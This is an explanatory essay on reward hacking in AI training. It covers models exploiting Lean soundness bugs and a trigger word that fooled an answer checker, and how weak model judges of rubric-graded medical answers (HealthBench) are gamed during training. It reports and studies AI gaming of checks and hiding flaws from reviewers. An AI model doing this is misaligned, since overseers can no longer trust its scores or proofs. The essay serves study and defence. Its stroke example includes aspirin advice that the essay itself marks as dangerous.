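Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, both expect models to cheat, but they disagree about whether experts would notice and have bet $256 on it. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof passes Comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, but nobody finds the flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be either a bug or a misleading formal statement.

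Thomas, who reviews Lean code for a living, thinks reviewers would notice a proof that exploits a bug, because it usually has to do something odd and Lean gives them many ways to inspect it. For example, if someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the kernel checks it. Max agrees that everyone who reviewed Kumar's proof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could tell it was cheating, but he thinks models will get better at hiding such tricks.

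The Collatz case doesn't settle the bet. Three days passed between the publication and the bug report, but Kumar wasn't trying hard to hide anything, and it's unclear when experts first looked. The size of a proof may matter more than how cleverly a flaw is hidden. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and nobody can read that much code looking for one strange definition. People have to rely on programs to search proofs of this size.

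Soundness bugs could do more damage when developers train models on Lean's verdicts. A soundness bug lets a model "prove" anything, while a weak unit test helps it with only one problem. The planted trigger word "python" was similarly general, since it made a checker accept every answer that contained it, and models stopped doing sums. A model is much less likely to find a soundness bug than to write a common word, but once it has, every use would earn the full reward. Max notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI was looking for all the bugs it reported or found some because a model was already exploiting them.

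Developers can test for this during training by including some statements they know to be false. If a proof of any of them is accepted, the checking has a fault. The statements should look like ordinary problems, since a capable model might recognise 0 = 1 as a test and not exploit the fault. Developers could also ask for proofs of both a conjecture and its negation. Accepting both would reveal a fault, even when nobody knows which is true.

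## Medical answers graded by written criteria

Lean can check whether a proof establishes its formal statement, but a worried person's question about a parent's health has no formal statement and no single right answer. Two good doctors would word their answers differently and might mention different things. With a rubric, graders judge an answer by a list of smaller questions about it instead of comparing it to an answer key.

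### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench, a widely used medical benchmark of this kind, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 different criteria. Physicians wrote them specifically for each conversation, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The model under test answers the user's last message, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

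Suppose a user writes that one side of her father's face has been drooping since this morning, he is slurring his words, and he wants to sleep it off. A model replies: "Don't let him. These are signs of a stroke, so call an ambulance now. While you wait, give him an aspirin, and tell the paramedics everything you have noticed." The aspirin advice is dangerous because bleeding causes some strokes, and aspirin can make bleeding worse. A grader using five invented criteria might score the reply like this.

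| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services at once | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Explains that the symptoms suggest a stroke | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Tells the user to note when the symptoms began | 3 | No | 0 |
| Uses words that a layperson understands | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin before a doctor has ruled out bleeding | −8 | Yes | −8 |

HealthBench adds the points of all the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the total of the positive points:

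$$\frac{10 + 5 + 2 - 8}{10 + 5 + 3 + 2} = \frac{9}{20} = 45\%$$

Without the aspirin recommendation, the reply would score 85%. A blank page would score zero, whereas the formula in the opening section would give it 8/28, or 29%, for not recommending aspirin. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues applied both formulas to one small model's HealthBench answers and got 21% and 47%.

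The judge's instructions also need care. Mahmoud and colleagues prompted the judge to give an explanation and then a verdict of true or false on each criterion. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them, but examples after "such as" are optional. For a negative criterion, the judge must return "true" when the answer does the bad thing, so it must not confuse meeting the criterion with being a good answer.

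OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a judge on 34 criteria that physicians had agreed were important. *Evaluating AI Models for Healthcare with HealthBench* reports that GPT-4.1's grades closely matched physicians' and that it ranked in the top half of the human annotators. This is reassuring, but these criteria are a tiny part of the benchmark, and the judge isn't always GPT-4.1. The version in the UK government's testing software, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini unless the user picks another model. On a different set of medical criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with medical experts on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini scored 76, and three leading models from early 2026 scored 80 to 81.

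### What a list of criteria adds to an overall rating

The list shows that the problem with the reply about the stroke was the aspirin, which a single rating of 4 out of 10 wouldn't show. A doctor who thinks the penalty for it is too small can change that penalty alone.

Written criteria also seem to help model judges grade more accurately. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, took practitioner-approved answers to about 3,000 HealthBench questions and made an altered version of each. Model judges then rated both versions from 1 to 10. Judges of every size scored the approved answer higher more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges improved most.

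But someone or something still has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion, and how plausible the answer sounds can affect that decision. In the example, "tell the paramedics everything you have noticed" is sensible and close to the third criterion. A generous judge might assume the user would mention when the symptoms began and award the 3 points, which would raise the score from 45% to 60%. Fluent writing swayed the human readers in an earlier section, and it could also sway a judge's decision on each criterion here.

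### How reliable model judges are

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,486 decisions about whether an answer met a single criterion. The answers came from general instruction-following tasks, not medicine, and the researchers kept only criteria on which four model judges had at first disagreed. On the 1,452 harder decisions, the accuracy of twelve judges ranged from 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.8% for OpenAI's o3, compared with 50% for guessing.

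These figures are for disputed cases, so they understate how often judges are right overall. o3's top score is also hard to interpret, because o3 was one of the two models that decided the correct labels for the harder set, and people agreed with the benchmark's labels on only 85% of a sample of 160. A perfect judge might therefore score no higher than o3 did.

How a judge receives the criteria can matter as much as which judge is used. GPT-4.1 was right 82% of the time when it graded one criterion per call and wrote out its reasoning, but 70% of the time when it graded the whole list at once. When three judges graded one set of answers using the whole list and gave no reasons, their estimates of the share of requirements met ranged from 55% to 80%. With one criterion per call and reasons, the estimates ranged from 62% to 74%. But when Mahmoud and colleagues tried both methods on medical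 criteria, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

Adding more judges helps less than one might hope because, as Iyengar found for mathematics answers, they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, for 1,000 pairs that a hundred people each had labelled. The effective number of independent votes among $k$ judges is

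$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous even to people, and judging medical criteria is a different task, so the exact figures may not apply to it.

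### Rubrics as training rewards

Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning where there is no answer key. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged the model's attempts. The reward was either the total weight of the criteria met or a single rating from 1 to 10 that the judge gave after seeing the whole list. The single rating worked best, improving the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to a model trained on ratings given without a list.

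A further experiment on HealthBench questions helps to separate the effect of the list from the effect of the knowledge in it.

| What the judge had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
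| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first row and the best one, and turning that answer into criteria added the other 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric significantly beat the reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models in the main comparison, so some of the gain may come from answers that suit this judge. A science model trained in a similar way had a smaller relative gain, up to 7%, on a multiple-choice test, but this result is more trustworthy because the test has an answer key.

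*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for criteria over ratings. The researchers collected 130,000 real user instructions and had a model look at good and bad responses to each one and write a checklist of the ways a response could fail. A model judge scored responses on each checklist item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce chance variation. When a program could check an item exactly, such as whether the letter R appears at least three times, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score.

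They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring of two responses, and the model improved on all five benchmarks. On one of them, InFoBench, training with the checklist raised its score from 78.1% to 84.1%, while training with the same judge but no checklist lowered it to 76.1%. Two reward models gave mixed results, but one beat the checklist by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. Three of the five benchmarks measure whether a response satisfies stated requirements, which is what a checklist rewards, so the paper's title is a little too general.

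### Credit that the judge shouldn't have given

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much of the improvement in rubric scores is real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers by the same criteria, so any difference in the scores came from the judges.

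On the model's answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on 17% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on 8%. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. The paper calls these figures false-positive and false-negative rates, but they are shares of all the criteria. The answers met only about 29% of the criteria, so GPT-4o-mini accepted roughly 15% of the unmet ones.

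Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge now marked as met but hadn't at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
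| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, the share rose by about 25 points under GPT-4o-mini for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters too.

The share of wrong credits can rise even if the model isn't exploiting the judge more. If 61 right and 39 wrong credits early in training became 21 right and 39 wrong ones later, the wrong share would go from 39% to 65% because the model had run out of real improvements. But there are other signs of trouble. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The model's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Training with the weaker judge still improved the model overall, but the last part of the training made it worse.

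A language model sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, as the generous judge did in the stroke example. In the rest, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in almost the same proportions.

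"Wrong" here means that all three models on the panel judged it wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because they required this unanimity, but if the panel members share errors, as Kohli's judges did, they could also reject criteria that an answer meets. In the comparison with medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, about the same as the panel members. That comparison used answers from older models, so it doesn't show how well any of these judges would grade answers from a model trained to get high scores from one of them.

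Training doesn't exploit every weakness in a model's judge. For *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted eight biases in model judges. Gupta and Joshi report that training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but not the other two. They also describe an experiment in which a model trained with a reasoning judge learned to write answers that fooled the stronger reference judge as well, so a second judge can miss the problem it is there to detect. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which compares the training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps, likewise warns that the stronger one is not ground truth.

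Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without a second judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then calculated the probability that the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability rose as the model learned to meet the criteria without being shown them. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until the end or very near it.

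### Criteria that the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can give full marks to a bad answer. Suppose a reply about the father's stroke meets all four positive criteria and doesn't mention aspirin, but adds, "If his face looks normal again within an hour, you can cancel the ambulance." This advice is dangerous because symptoms that fade can be a warning sign of a worse stroke. None of the five criteria covers this advice, so the reply scores 100%.

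Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical model trained with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it graded by the rubric, but preferred the answers of the model from before training on 78.4% when it compared them without the rubric.

| Rating without the rubric | Before training | After training |
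|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Factual correctness | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Conciseness | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Relevance | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Overall | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The content of the rubrics suggests why. About 90% of their weight was for things an answer should include, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% was for errors or unwanted content. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the share of the rubrics' required safety disclaimers that they included rose from 26% to 60%. Longer answers also contained more false claims.

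The researchers also showed the rubric to the untrained model. Its score from the panel rose from 25% to 75%, far above anything that training achieved without the rubric. Evidently the model could already meet most of the criteria but had no information about which ones the rubric contained. Without that information, mentioning everything that might be relevant is a good way to raise the score, even if readers don't want such an answer.

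The judges in the comparison without the rubric still had criteria to follow, however. The prompt required them to rate the five qualities in the table before giving an overall score, and to score a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate answer. In effect, they used a different rubric that gave more weight to errors and length. No doctors compared the answers, so it isn't certain that patients would have been better off with the old ones. The lower rating for factual correctness is the most worrying result, because a preference for short answers can't easily explain it.

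HealthBench's own criteria are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on errors and unwanted content. When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell only from 4.6 to 4.4. This smaller decline doesn't show that training on balanced criteria would have prevented the problem, because the same trained model wrote both sets of answers and its HealthBench answers were also shorter.

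Regrading by the same criteria doesn't help, because even a doctor using them would have to give the reply about cancelling the ambulance 100%. To find a missing criterion, someone has to read whole answers that scored well and ask what is wrong with them. Viswanathan and colleagues did something like this when their early models began to write overviews of a response instead of the response itself. They began requiring, in every checklist and with the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly and without excessive or off-topic information.

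### Whether a cheap judge is good enough

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) seems to disagree about the value of a better judge. The team trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench and on rubrics for legal and financial questions, using a range of judges. Three leading models then graded the results. Gemma 4 26B, a judge that anyone can download, came within one point of the best judge on average and captured 95% of the possible improvement. It cost about $0.45 per thousand HealthBench tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6.

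The researchers picked Gemma after seeing how all the judges had performed, which makes its results look better than they should. A simpler rule, picking the cheapest judge that agreed with the reference at least 80% of the time, left an average gap of 2.7 points. On the full mix of HealthBench questions, the gap was 6.2 points and the rule captured only 46% of the improvement. The researchers also never trained a model with Claude Opus 4.6 itself, because it was too expensive.

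The two papers hardly conflict on the HealthBench score. Mahmoud and colleagues found a gap between their two judges of 2.7 points when taking each run at its best and 3.9 points at the end, close to the gaps in the newer paper. A cheap judge also isn't necessarily weak, since newer small models can be more accurate than GPT-4o-mini. Plesner and colleagues agree that a very weak judge does harm. Their smallest model ended up worse than before training when they used the least accurate of the judges they discuss.

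They do show that, among the better candidates, a judge's agreement with the reference is a poor predictor of how well it works for training. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76 on hard HealthBench questions. Training Qwen3 8B with Gemma as the judge worked well, but training it with itself as the judge left it below its starting score. The paper doesn't establish why. The self-judge's errors may have been the exploitable kind described in the section on faulty checkers, which can't be identified from an agreement score.

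The two papers do not overlap on missing criteria. Plesner and colleagues scored their trained models only by rubric, so all three reference judges could have scored longer answers with more false claims as improvements. The results support using a cheap judge to raise a rubric score, but they can't show whether a higher score means better medical advice.

### Grading each step of a solution

Judgements can also be more specific if a process reward model, or step grader, scores each step of a model's reasoning. Such a grader could detect that someone had reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, which an answer checker would miss because 1/4 is correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which popularized the idea, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a grader on people's labels for individual steps in mathematics solutions. It picked out correct solutions better than a grader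 trained only on final answers.

The labels are expensive because someone has to judge every step. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in that dataset are wrong. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) finds that step graders are easier to exploit than graders of final answers, since a model can earn reward with long but empty intermediate steps.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a reward gain came from style. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using a step grader's scores as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. They then had the trained model's solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics.

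| Solutions to new problems | Average score from the step grader |
|---|---|
| From the model before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained model | 0.641 |
| From the trained model, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of the 0.395 that training had added to the score. Rephrasing ordinary solutions barely changed the scores that two larger step graders gave, so the loss probably wasn't just a side effect of rewording. The paper attributes the other 57% to content, but that part can't have reflected much real improvement either, because the model still got almost every problem wrong. AIME problems are very hard for such a small model, and a model with more correct solutions to reinforce might have learned more mathematics and less style.

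Like the model judges described earlier, step graders can also accept empty or formulaic answers.

A step grader's accuracy on ordinary solutions is a poor guide to how well it resists such tricks. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five of them on 4,687 solutions, changing each solution without affecting its correctness. Some graders were most affected by where a step appeared, others by extra steps, and the most accurate grader on unchanged solutions could be less robust than others. This kind of test needs no new labels, and a developer can run it before training, much as Xin tested answer checkers by rewriting correct answers.
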